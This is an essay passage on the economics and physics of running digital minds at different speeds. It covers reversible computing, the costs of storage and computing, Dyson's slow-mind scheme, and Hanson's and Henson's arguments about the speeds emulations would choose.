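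At k times the cheapest rate, hardware costs √(ah)/k per operation and energy costs k√(ah). Dividing their sum by the minimum gives

cost per operation = (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum

| Rate (k) | Cost per operation | Cost per second of clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |

Running slightly faster or slower than the cheapest rate adds little to the cost of an operation, and running at twice that rate adds 25%. Far above the cheapest rate, the cost per operation rises in proportion to the rate, so the cost per second rises with the square of the rate.

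When hardware gets cheaper, the speed that minimizes cost per operation falls. If the rent falls to a quarter, the best t doubles and the cost per operation halves. Hanson therefore expects owners to use manufacturing improvements partly to run more operations and partly to run each gate more slowly. A conventional chip, by contrast, uses about the same energy per operation at any clock rate for a given voltage, so slowing it down only adds rent.

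### More devices instead of faster ones

A mind can run twice as fast by using twice as many devices, each running at the speed that minimizes the cost per operation. That cost doesn't change, so neither does the cost of a subjective second. Running devices more slowly can save money when energy is expensive. If an owner replaces one chip with two running at half the speed, each uses a quarter of the original chip's power, so together they do the same work with half the power. Frank calls this approach "Running Faster by Running Slower". Quanta Magazine (2025) describes it as the main attraction of reversible chips for AI, where much of the work is parallel.

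The method works only while the mind's work can be divided further, and serial steps soon set a limit. In the circuits that Łukowski and colleagues studied, a signal passes through one gate every quarter of a clock cycle, which is half a nanosecond at 500 megahertz. The earlier estimate for an emulation was 300 serial cycles for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. If each of those cycles takes 20 gates in a row, the signal must pass through 6,000 gates, which would take 3 microseconds. The speedup would be 33×, before counting delays from messages or memory.

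If 500 megahertz were the cheapest rate, the mind could reach 33× by adding hardware, without raising the cost per subjective second. Reaching 330× would require a 5-gigahertz clock for the gates in the longest chains, and their operations would cost five times as much. Gates that can run slower without delaying the computation could stay at 500 megahertz.

The cheapest rate might be far lower than 500 megahertz. Frank's team at Sandia National Laboratories designed a power clock for 230 kilohertz, the rate at which an earlier study had found the least energy loss. At four gates per cycle, the same emulation would run at 0.015×, and a subjective minute would take more than an hour. The team minimised only energy, though, and the cheapest rate would be higher with rent included.

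### Frank's scaling analysis

Frank's main argument for reversible computers is about large machines, which can release heat only through their surfaces. Once a conventional machine produces as much heat as its surface can shed, making it thicker adds no useful capacity, but a reversible machine can use the extra thickness by running more slowly.

Suppose the machine has surface area A and depth d, so the number of devices is proportional to A·d. If each runs at rate r, its heat per second is proportional to r². The total heat, A·d·r², can't exceed an amount proportional to A, so r has to fall as 1/√d. The total rate of computation is then

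A × d × 1/√d = A√d

A reversible machine 100 times as thick could do ten times as much work per second, with each device running at a tenth of the rate. Making a cubic machine a million times larger in volume would raise its throughput 10,000-fold if it were conventional and 100,000-fold if it were reversible. Large reversible machines therefore suit many minds, or one mind with a lot of parallel work. A mind already limited by serial steps would think more slowly in the thicker machine.

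This calculation ignores leakage and the extra steps of Bennett's method. Frank also analysed the worst case, in which a program has no efficient reversible version. Cutting the total cost of computing by a factor of N would then require about N^2.56 times less leakage and devices about N^1.59 times cheaper. These factors are roughly 360 and 39 for a tenfold gain, and 47.8 million and 59,000 for a thousandfold gain, which Frank calls "Ambitious but doable". No existing technology comes close to meeting the thousandfold requirements, and most of the gain depends on manufacturing continuing to get cheaper for decades.

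Communication could also remove the advantage. At Cambridge, the mathematician Hannah Earley studied reversible machines whose parts run without a common clock. Random motion makes the parts drift out of step, and realigning them erases information about how far each had drifted. Frank reports that she found even moderately frequent exchanges between parts cancel the better scaling, though a fixed saving may survive. An emulation's parts exchange impulses constantly, so they would probably need a shared power clock to keep them in step from the start.

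Energy loss may not be proportional to speed in every device. In some quantum systems, the chance of wasting energy falls exponentially as the system changes more slowly. A switch that worked this way could run much faster for the same loss, but Frank leaves open whether the circuits that drive it would cancel the benefit.

### Test chips in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced reversible hardware comes from Vaire, a London company that Earley co-founded in 2021 and Frank later joined. Its Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon.

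The chip is a small demonstration. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, using shift registers, which pass bits along a line, and adders. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a data rate of 500 megahertz and energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors. If these factors compare the energy an ordinary circuit would use with the energy Ice River used, the savings are 29% and 44%. The adder figure matches the one in Science News and is the better guide to how much energy computing would save.

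Vaire had hoped for a somewhat larger saving. In May 2025 it said that tests of its components suggested it could halve the electricity used for many computations. Nobody had independently verified this claim when Kahn (2025) reported it in Fortune. Even a 30% saving across a whole machine would let a mind run only about 1.4 times faster on the same power.

Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream. Packing chips more closely could make up for the lower speed, but at a higher cost. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. He has collaborated with Frank, so he isn't a fully independent judge. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon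 as a proof of concept.

Simulations suggest that larger savings are possible. Łukowski and colleagues modelled adiabatic gates with 16-nanometre transistors and found that they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary gates, with the largest savings at lower clock rates. Superconducting circuits could do much better. Frank cites simulations of a design from Yokohama National University that loses less energy per operation than the Landauer limit at about 10 megahertz. The circuits work at 4 kelvin, but Frank calculates that their combination of energy loss and delay would still beat that of the best future silicon if the energy loss were multiplied by 1,000 to account for cooling.

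### Losses that remain

The power clock is the hardest part to build. A reversible chip needs about as much energy for its signals as an ordinary one, but the power clock has to recover most of it in every cycle. If the power clock loses 10% of this energy, the chip can't save more than 90%, however well its logic works. *RENESIS* (2026) also notes that efficient circuits lose their savings when the clock generator is inefficient.

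In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) identifies inductors, the components that store energy between cycles, as an obstacle to reversible logic because ordinary ones lose too much of that energy. He proposes superconducting inductors, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field and take up less space. He calculates that they could power a square-centimetre reversible chip that replaces a 14-watt conventional one. Replacing a high-end AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of these inductors.

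Leakage limits how far a circuit can usefully slow down, because a device that takes ten times as long over an operation leaks ten times as much energy during it. In the cost formula, leakage adds a cost that grows with time, as rent does, so the cheapest speed is faster and every operation is more expensive. Leakage also sets a minimum energy loss, which Frank finds is proportional to the square root of the leakage, so cutting that minimum tenfold requires cutting leakage a hundredfold. In the 16-nanometre simulations, transistors with a low threshold voltage saved energy above about 100 megahertz, but below that they leaked so much that standard ones did better.

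Some energy losses per operation are the same at any speed. In the gates that Łukowski and colleagues simulated, the transistor that returns charge to the supply switches off once the clock voltage drops below its threshold, and the energy of the remaining charge is lost as heat. Complicated gates also trap charge inside. These losses don't change which speed is cheapest, but they limit how much energy slowing down can save.

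Reversible circuits also need more space. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, and signals have to wait for the right phase of the clock. In a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only hold signals until later gates are ready for them. In its *Software Whitepaper*, Vaire accepts the extra silicon in exchange for recovered energy.

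An adiabatic gate of this kind also charges one of its two outputs in every cycle, even if the bit hasn't changed. An ordinary gate that changes in one cycle out of ten uses on average a tenth as much energy as one that changes every cycle, so its adiabatic replacement has to recover more than 90% of the signal energy to use less energy. This is a serious handicap for brain simulations, in which very few neurons fire at each step.

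Errors are a smaller problem than they might seem. Frank shows that the share of energy a circuit recovers can't exceed the share of bits that are correct, because an error misdirects a bit's energy. Error-correcting codes can't lower the signal energy needed for a given reliability. But a reversible circuit can make errors exponentially rarer by using stronger signals, and still recover most of the signal energy. Any errors that do occur have to be erased, and they can stop Bennett's backward run from clearing its trail.

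### Whether reversible logic can scale

Cannell doubts reversible computing partly because of the wiring inside chips. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes him as writing that light is too bulky for short connections and that reversible signals in electronic wires would need superconductors. It replies that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell's requirement also seems too strict, since the adiabatic formula applies to ordinary wires with resistance, provided the voltage changes slowly enough. Ice River recovered some of its energy without superconductors. His doubts are more persuasive for fast minds, because the voltage has to change quickly and the wires lose more energy.

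The history of the field supports caution too. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips since the 1990s. Many of the chips worked as intended, but none led to a design complex enough to sell. He describes a possible "infinite loop", in which critics list the same problems after each project and the next project's funders accept them as risks. His own proposal hasn't yet produced a chip. He thinks the most feasible early use is in controllers for quantum computers, which already operate at 4 kelvin. The controller he analyses gives off at most 165 milliwatts.

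## What a faster or slower mind would cost

Whoever runs a digital mind has to pay for storage and computing. Storage holds the mind's state, meaning the strengths of its connections and everything else that distinguishes it from other minds. Computing turns each state into the next. An hour of storage costs the same at any speed, but the cost of computing depends on how much thinking the mind does in that hour.

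Let M be the cost of storing the mind for one second of clock time, and k the cost of computing one subjective second. At speedup S, each second of clock time costs

C(S) = M + k·S

and each subjective second costs

C(S) ÷ S = M/S + k

A subjective second gets cheaper as the mind speeds up, because the mind's data is stored for less real time. If each subjective second has a fixed cost k of $1, and storage costs M are a tenth of a cent per real second, a subjective second costs $1.001 in total at human speed, $2 at a thousandth of that speed and $11 at a ten-thousandth.

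The formula treats k as fixed, but k rises once the mind runs fast enough. The full curve has four parts:

| Speed | What going 1% faster adds to the cost per second of clock time |
|---|---|
| Very slow | Almost nothing, because storage makes up most of the bill |
| Wide middle range | About 1% |
| Above the top cheap speed | More than 1% |
| Maximum | No payment buys more speed |

### Why cost might be proportional to speed

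Hanson's case for a wide middle range starts from the fact that brains do many things at once, using cells that change slowly. He explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that an emulation is so parallel that it runs faster on more processors.

Suppose a processor needs 1 microsecond to advance one neuron by 0.1 milliseconds. It can then simulate 100 neurons in real time by updating them in turn. If the owner doubles the number of processors, each handles only 50 neurons and the emulation runs at 2×. A subjective second costs the same as before, because the owner rents twice as many processors for half as long. If each processor instead handles 10,000 neurons, the emulation runs at 0.01× and costs a hundredth as much per hour as it would at real-time speed.

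In this example, neurons stop sharing processors at 100×, when each has its own. To run the mind faster, the owner has to divide the work of a single neuron or use faster circuits. Hanson expects both methods to allow much higher speeds, and thinks cost is probably proportional to speed within at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. Above that range, he expects the premium for extra speed to grow until it becomes infinite at some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

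The billionfold speedup looks too high even on Hanson's own assumptions. A neuron's 20-millisecond reaction would have to take 20 picoseconds. The fastest circuits in *Scales* could switch only 13 times in that period, and just adding up 10,000 inputs takes 14 rounds. Signals that cross the brain in 1.25 milliseconds would have to cross it in 1.25 picoseconds, in which light travels less than half a millimetre.

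### The dispute over linear cost

One objection to Hanson's view is that processors waste more energy the faster they run, so a mind at 1,000× speed would cost far more than 1,000 times as much. Defenders reply that the owner would speed up the mind by adding processors, without raising their clock rates. This argument works even if only one kind of processor exists and it has a fixed clock rate.

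That reply is correct as long as the work can still be divided. Once it can't be divided further, the owner has to speed up the circuits themselves. On ordinary chips, power rises by about 3% for each extra 1% of speed, according to the cube rule. On reversible hardware running far above its cheapest device rate, total cost rises by about 2% for each extra 1% of speed.

The more serious objection is that communication between processors limits speed. Suppose every processor needs data from the whole brain at every step. Ten processors running the mind ten times as fast would each need all the data ten times as often, so total traffic would rise a hundredfold. If their shared network can carry only ten times the traffic of a human-speed emulation, the mind can't run faster than about 3.2 times human speed, however many processors the owner buys. On this view, any hardware has a most efficient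 speed, and running a mind ten times faster or slower than that would waste money.

Most neurons don't need data from the whole brain, though. If the brain is divided into small cubes, the traffic per subjective second grows only with the cube root of the speed. If links account for 1% of the cost at human speed, the extra link capacity would raise the cost of a subjective second by 9% at 1,000× and roughly double it at 1,000,000×. Connections between distant regions would add to this, but traffic volume alone needn't end the proportional range early.

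Delay is harder to buy off, because of Amdahl's law. Let W be the processor time that one subjective second takes, and d the time that the processors spend waiting for one another during it. With n processors,

clock time per subjective second = W/n + d

The highest possible speed, S_max, is 1/d. If processors cost the same per second however many the owner rents, the cost of a subjective second is proportional to

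W ÷ (1 − S/S_max)

A subjective second costs 11% more than the minimum at a tenth of the maximum speed, twice the minimum at half the maximum speed, and ten times the minimum at 90% of the maximum speed. If "nearly proportional" allows a premium of 11%, the top cheap speed is a tenth of the maximum.

If processors have to exchange signals after every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, the highest speed that is still cheap is 100× when each exchange takes 0.1 microseconds and 10× when it takes 1 microsecond. In practice, delays tend to grow as the owner adds processors, which would lower both speeds.

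For a top cheap speed of a million times human speed, each exchange would have to finish in 10 picoseconds, the time light takes to travel 3 millimetres. If the parts needed to exchange signals only once per 20-millisecond reaction, they would have 2 nanoseconds, enough for light to travel 60 centimetres. Much of the disagreement over Hanson's figure is therefore about how often the parts of a brain need to exchange signals.

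Measurements so far support the critics. The square-millimetre model of cortex ran only 26% faster on two AMD servers than on one, so each subjective second took 59% more server time. It ran slower on eight Graphcore chips than on four. Fast modes for language models also increase the cost per hour by a larger factor than they increase the speed.

The Graphcore model needs four chips just to hold its synapses, so running it at half speed would still have taken four. On that design, storage determines the number of chips at every speed up to the maximum, and there is no range in which cost rises in proportion to speed. A slower mind could save money only by moving its state to cheaper memory and letting somebody else use the chips in the meantime.

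None of these machines was designed to run a whole brain as fast as possible, so the tests don't rule out purpose-built hardware that keeps cost proportional to speed at higher speeds. For closely connected tissue on the processors of 2026, cost seems to rise in proportion to speed only up to about human speed on ordinary servers, and up to at most about 20 times human speed on the best chips. For larger models, in which each processor holds much more tissue, that limit might be below human speed.

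A mind may also be able to afford short bursts above its normal speed. It could rent extra hardware, or let its hardware warm up and cool it later. If the hardware were as efficient as a brain, a cubic metre of water warming by 20 degrees could absorb the heat from 4.2 seconds at 1,000,000×, or seven subjective weeks. With hardware as inefficient as the Graphcore chips, the same water could absorb the heat from 65 milliseconds at 1,000×, or about one subjective minute. Delaying the cooling saves on cooling equipment, but the mind still needs enough processors and power for its highest speed.

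### The slowest sensible speed

Halving a slow mind's speed halves its computing bill but leaves its storage bill unchanged. The two bills are equal when

S = M/k

and the mind then costs 2M per second of clock time. Halving the speed again saves only a quarter of the total, and stopping altogether saves half. Hanson therefore took M/k as roughly the slowest speed that makes economic sense.

He estimated it in 2015 with figures from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) gives his result as 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. At the middle speed, a thousand years would feel like three seconds.

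AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) puts the brain's contents at 10 to 100 terabytes and the price of storage at $30 per terabyte. If the owner replaces the drives every five years, storage costs 0.7 to 7 cents per hour. Computing at human speed costs $4,700 to $170,000 per hour, based on how many messages per second a computer can send along the links of a network. Dividing the storage cost by the computing cost gives a slowest sensible speed between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times human speed, well above Hanson's middle estimate.

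Other estimates of how much computing the brain does imply prices from $3 per hour to $1 trillion per hour. The highest price gives a speed of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to Hanson's lower limit. The lowest price gives speeds of up to 0.02, far above his upper limit, so he seems to have given little weight to the cheapest estimates.

Hanson also assumed that storage and computing would keep getting cheaper at similar rates, so the ratio of their prices would hold for decades. Storage has not kept getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that a 30-terabyte hard drive cost $1,216 in August 2026, up from $495 a year earlier. That is $41 per terabyte, a third more than the price AI Impacts used in its 2015 calculation. A flash drive of the same size cost $22,600. These prices come from VDURA, which sells systems that combine the two kinds of drive,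 and buyers without long-term contracts were paying more for hard drives. Working memory is far more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Micron announces 512GB DDR5-9200 memory modules with 16W power draw* puts the price of a 256-gigabyte server module at around $19,000.

Customers paid an average of $2.74 per hour to rent one of Nvidia's H100 chips in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At the price customers paid, a human-speed emulation would cost $274,000 per hour if it needs a cluster of 100,000 such chips, the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues suggest. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough for a mind with human abilities, a single chip might be sufficient, at $2.74 per hour.

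With 100 terabytes of state and hardware that lasts five years, the slowest sensible speeds are:

| Where the state is stored | Storage cost per hour | With 100,000 chips | With one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | $0.09 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| Flash drives | $1.72 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 |
| Server memory | $169 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 |

For an emulation stored on hard drives, the result is about 3,000 times faster than Hanson's middle estimate, though still within his range. It could be ten times faster or slower, depending on the size of the state. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* explains that the figure of 10 to 100 terabytes assumes one byte per synapse and nothing stored elsewhere. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a newer estimate of about 1,000 terabytes.

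Hanson's middle estimate would be right if an hour at human speed cost about $900 million. It could cost that much if an emulation had to track individual protein complexes, although storing the emulation's state would then take more memory too.

The last column of the table is less realistic than the others. A mind that needs only one chip would probably have a state much smaller than 100 terabytes, and the chip couldn't read that much data fast enough to run the mind at human speed. With a state of 1 terabyte on hard drives, the slowest sensible speed would be about 0.0003×. The entry of 60 still shows that running slowly isn't always cheap. If a mind needs little computing but has to keep a large state in expensive memory, storage can account for most of its cost even when it runs faster than a human.

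In the hard-drive case with 100,000 chips, storage costs about $810 per year. Spending another $810 on computing buys less than 11 seconds of subjective experience. Running at human speed for the whole year would cost $2.4 billion. A mind with a few thousand dollars a year could therefore exist indefinitely if it were content with seconds of experience per year.

The calculation leaves out the cost of starting and stopping. The cheapest way to run so slowly is to leave the state on a drive and rent a cluster for occasional bursts, but 100,000 chips cost $4,600 for every minute they sit idle while data loads. A 30-terabyte hard drive takes more than a day to read at typical speeds, so the owner would have to spread each mind's state across many drives or copy it to flash memory before the rental began. Longer, rarer bursts would also lower the loading cost per hour of thinking, but at an average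 of 3 × 10⁻⁷ of human speed, bursts of one subjective hour would be more than three centuries apart.

Faster minds could also use cheap storage to archive themselves. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes. At $274,000 per hour, five minutes of thought at human speed costs about $23,000, and the hard drives for one 100-terabyte copy cost about $4,000. Saving a full copy every five minutes would add about 18% to the cost of thinking, or less if the owner deleted old copies or saved only what had changed.

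### Dyson's slow minds

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson concluded that a mind could think forever on a fixed store of energy if it kept slowing down. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so if the universe expands and cools without end, the minimum energy for a thought falls towards zero.

Dyson imagined minds that alternate between activity and hibernation. Suppose a mind spends half of its remaining energy in each active period, and hibernates until the temperature has halved. It has half as much energy to spend as in the previous period, but each thought also costs half as much, so it has the same number of thoughts. The energy it uses adds up to

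½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

times the original store, while the number of thoughts grows without limit. Hibernation also gives the mind time to radiate its waste heat.

The mind has to think more slowly as well as use less energy per thought. If its speed falls in proportion to temperature, its power use while awake falls with the square of the temperature, because it has fewer thoughts per second and each one takes less energy. A mind that ran at human speed at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would run at 0.01× human speed at 3 kelvin and use a ten-thousandth of the power. Its hibernations would also get longer, but it wouldn't experience them.

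Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, Dyson's scheme fails, because the universe will never cool below a certain temperature. Any observer will receive faint radiation from the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which light can never reach them. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that a finite store of energy could then support only a finite number of thoughts.

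The number could still be enormous. The minimum temperature would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, at which erasing a bit takes roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. If a mind erased 10¹⁵ bits per subjective second and used no other energy, one joule would last it more than 10³⁰ subjective years.

A mind that used reversible computing and erased nothing wouldn't have to wait for the universe to cool. It would still have to slow down, because adiabatic circuits lose energy per operation in proportion to their speed. If it ran each subjective year at half the speed of the year before, it would lose half as much energy each year, and the total would be finite. But errors and leakage set a minimum loss per operation at any temperature above absolute zero, and the slowest circuits leak the most per operation.

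Both versions of the scheme also need storage that uses almost no energy. In Dyson's universe, M is measured in watts, and a hibernating mind has to preserve its memory for longer and longer periods. If repairing damage and correcting errors took a constant trillionth of a watt, upkeep would eventually exhaust any finite store of energy, even if thinking used none.

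## Which speeds minds would choose

Hanson analyzes the choice of a digital mind's speed in terms of supply and demand. He expects the cost of running a mind to rise in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. Within that range, a subjective hour of thought would cost the same at any speed, so the owner could choose the speed that makes the thought most valuable. He lists seven factors that affect this value. Three favor matching the pace of the mind's surroundings, and the other four mostly favor running faster.

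### Keeping pace with bodies and partners

A mind that controls a body gains little from reacting much faster than the body can move. Human fingers and hands naturally swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, about as long as a human takes to react. Smaller parts swing faster, so a smaller body suits a faster mind. Hanson calculates that a body about a millimetre tall would suit an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, though gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger. An emulation driving a full-sized lorry would gain little from that speed.

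Conversation also works best between minds of similar speed. A mind that runs eight times faster than its partner waits eight subjective minutes for each minute of the partner's speech. Hanson therefore expects emulations that often talk to each other to settle on shared speeds, and those that deal with ordinary humans to stay near human speed. A slow emulation could also move to faster hardware for a meeting.

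Distance limits conversation too. Hanson's rule is that a virtual meeting works well if signal delays are shorter than the participants' reaction times. An emulation running at 1,000× with a subjective reaction time of a tenth of a second notices any delay above 0.1 milliseconds of clock time. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between emulations 15 kilometres apart, which is the limit Hanson gives. In glass fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit would be 10 kilometres. The distance shrinks in proportion to the emulations' speed, so at 1,000,000× they would have to be within 15 metres of each other, even without the delay from fibre.

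### Deadlines, rivals, large tasks and rest

Speed is worth more when the world changes quickly. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in size every few weeks, so a project that took a month might be out of date before it was finished. He thinks owners would use faster minds for any project that would otherwise take much of a doubling time, and for any project racing a competitor. He also expects emulations slower than 1,000× to see their jobs change before their careers end. A month contains 82 subjective years at 1,000×, enough for a working life, but only eight at 100×.

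In a negotiation or an argument, the faster side can consider more replies before it has to speak. During a ten-second pause, an emulation running at 10× human speed has 100 seconds to think. Hanson expects leaders to run faster than their subordinates because more depends on the outcome of leaders' arguments.

One fast mind can also replace several slower ones that would have to keep explaining their work to each other. It may be less skilled at some of the tasks, and it loses time switching between them, so replacing the slower minds is worthwhile only when the tasks must fit together closely. Hanson's main examples are design and management. A single very fast emulation might write every part of a large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a big organisation.

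Finally, a worker can run faster while resting than while working. Hanson expects emulations to work about 12 hours of each subjective day. If an emulation ran at eight times its working speed for the other 12 hours, its rest would take only as long as 1.5 hours of work, and it would be at work 89% of the time instead of 50%. As long as cost is proportional to speed, this rest would cost no more than resting at working speed.

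### The estimate of 1,000×

In the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the first emulations would run near human speed, but that most would soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000× human speed (250× to 4,000×).

Two of the pressures favour speeds near 1,000×. Much below that speed, a career outlasts the job it began with, and much above it, signals take noticeably long to cross a city. Both limits depend on guesses about the economy. If the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, an emulation could fit 82 subjective years into one doubling time at only 82×. If the colleagues an emulation needed all ran on hardware within 150 metres, they could talk without noticeable delay at 100,000×. Different assumptions about the economy could therefore move the estimate by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

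Hanson also expects speeds to cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the last. Starting from human speed, steps of exactly eight would give 8×, 64×, 512× and 4,096×. Clusters would form because minds benefit from running at the same speed as their partners, but that doesn't by itself determine the size of the steps. Cities might divide into districts by speed.

The clusters would also act as social classes. Hanson argues that faster emulations would have higher status because they would more often be bosses, host meetings and hear news first. Running faster also takes more hardware, so poor emulations would often have to run slowly.

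He expects typical speeds to fall slowly after the early rise, as cities spread out. If a city became twice as wide, its residents would have to halve their speed to keep the same subjective delay across it. They would give up some speed to have more people to choose from as coworkers.

### Why not run everyone at top speed?

Readers on LessWrong questioned this picture in *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a discussion of one of Hanson's talks. In the talk, Hanson described a firm of 256 workers in teams of four, with 64 team bosses. An ordinary firm would need three more levels of management above them, with 16, 4 and 1 people. Hanson would replace those 21 managers with one boss who runs 21 times faster than everyone else and deals with all 64 team bosses directly.

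One commenter asked why only the boss should be fast. Sixteen workers, four team bosses and one chief, all running at 16×, could do nearly the same work in the same time as Hanson's firm. They would use almost the same amount of computing, but only 21 minds would have to be stored instead of 321. The faster workers would also gain experience sooner. The same reasoning applies at 100× and 1,000×, so the commenter concluded that everyone should run at the top cheap speed except emulations with physical jobs, which the commenter understood Hanson to put at a fifth of the total.

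For an emulation that runs at human speed on 100,000 chips, storing fewer minds would save almost nothing, because even server memory adds less than a tenth of a percent to the bill at 2026 prices. The objection is much stronger for hardware like the Graphcore chips, which have to hold every synapse on the chip. Sixteen minds then need sixteen times as many chips as one mind at 16×, even if the sixteen run slowly.

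A related argument for speed is that a single fast mind has to study a problem only once. Suppose a job takes 1,000 subjective years of work, and each participant must first study for one year. One mind at 1,000× would finish in 1,001 subjective years, or about one year of clock time. A thousand people at human speed would take two years and use a total of 2,000 subjective years, not counting meetings. Emulations can avoid most of this duplicated study, because one can study at high speed and then make a thousand copies of itself. The copies would still have to tell each other what they learned during the job.

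Hanson replied that fast emulations have to be close together to talk naturally, which puts them on expensive land, so they wouldn't want to run faster than their work with others requires. The commenter answered that even cheap land would hold plenty of fast minds to talk to, and that a fast mind could slow down for occasional distant conversations. Hanson responded that a task requires particular people. This is convincing for a specialist with colleagues all over a city, but less so for the commenter's firm of 21 minds, whose hardware might fit into one building.

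Another commenter suggested that a firm might need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. Sixteen fast workers would then each have to learn sixteen languages. This is a reason to use large, slow teams in some cases, but it doesn't apply to a firm whose workers all do similar jobs.

Hanson's better reply was that most tasks have a deadline, and finishing much sooner brings only a small reward. The arithmetic mostly supports him, even in an economy that doubles every month, where money grows by more than 2% per day. At 1,000×, a subjective year of work takes 8.8 hours, and at 1,000,000× it takes 32 seconds. If the project's value grows with the economy, finishing 8.8 hours earlier is worth less than 1% of that value. For a project of ten subjective years, the gain is about 9%.

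The best speed therefore depends largely on whether cost is exactly proportional to speed. If it is, even a gain of 1% is a reason to go faster, and the commenter is right that most workers should run at the top cheap speed unless distance prevents it. But a small premium for speed reverses this result. By the earlier calculation from Amdahl's law, a mind running at a tenth of its maximum speed costs 11% more per subjective second than a slow one, more than even the ten-year project would gain.

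### Henson's race to the maximum

Keith Henson, an engineer and early advocate of space settlement, expects minds to run as fast as physics allows. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he argues that intelligence is sexually attractive and that seeming intelligent partly depends on thinking faster than the person you want to impress. He therefore expects everybody to try to be faster than everybody else, and nobody to be able to stop before reaching the physical limit. He puts that limit at about a million times human speed, and possibly a hundred times higher.

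The millionfold figure comes from comparing a modest 200-megahertz chip with the brain, which he assumes runs at about 200 cycles per second. If simulating each 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity takes 300 serial cycles, as estimated earlier, the same chip would run only 67 times as fast as the brain.

Henson's more original point is that fast minds would have to live in small communities. He takes two subjective seconds as the longest comfortable wait for a reply, which at 1,000,000× allows a distance of 300 metres. He imagines a hollow sphere of that width, deep in the ocean for cooling, with about 28 million minds in a single layer on its surface, each in a 10-centimetre cube. A tenfold increase in speed would cut the sphere's width tenfold and its surface area and population a hundredfold. Henson calls the result a "physics-enforced oligarchy".

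| Speedup | Distance for a reply within 0.1 subjective seconds | Distance for a reply within 2 subjective seconds | Largest community (Henson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000× | 150 m | 3 km | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000,000× | 15 m | 300 m | 28 million |
| 10,000,000× | 1.5 m | 30 m | 280,000 |
| 100,000,000× | 15 cm | 3 m | 2,800 |

The sphere would use 540 gigawatts, or about 20 kilowatts per mind, assuming hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain. On hardware only as efficient as the Graphcore chips, a single mind at that speed would need 1.3 terawatts, more than twice what Henson allows for all 28 million.

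Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems* that emulations reproduce by being copied, so competition would favour those that spent little effort attracting partners. Some desire to impress partners would remain, but emulations would still be limited by what they could afford, and a mind a million times faster should cost a million times more. Spending like a billionaire is probably attractive today, but most people don't do it.

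He also doubted that conversational delay determines the size of a community. People maintained shared cultures when letters took weeks, and many separate cultures survive now that anyone can telephone anyone. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. This objection conflicts somewhat with Hanson's own estimate, which relies on signal delays across a city to keep speeds near 1,000×. He can partly reconcile the two because emulations would meet by sending signals, so signal delay would replace commuting time. But if emulations worked well by letter, as people once did, distance would limit their speeds much less.

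Hanson's case against sexual display as the main cause seems right, but other contests could start the same kind of race. Henson mentions share trading, in which firms have moved their computers close to the exchanges to save a few microseconds. By the figures he quotes, high-frequency firms were only 2% of American trading firms but made nearly three quarters of the trades. Hanson's examples include negotiations and races between projects, and he counts "overly fast ems" (emulations) among the likely market failures. Each side in a negotiation gains by being faster than the other, but if both double their speed, both pay more and neither gains an advantage.

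Such races probably wouldn't push the whole population to maximum speed. A trader needs to be faster than other traders, but the accountant who prepares the firm's tax return has no reason to keep up with them. Henson's view is most plausible for the minority of jobs in which a slight speed advantage decides who wins.

### Projects that have to wait

Most work also includes steps that faster thinking can't speed up. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, illustrates this with a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for every day outside. Google could send its programmers in for a day and get back a year's worth of software improvements, but it would still have to test the improvements in real conditions, review them and deliver them to customers. Medical researchers in the room could read many papers, but they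 couldn't run a trial on patients outside.

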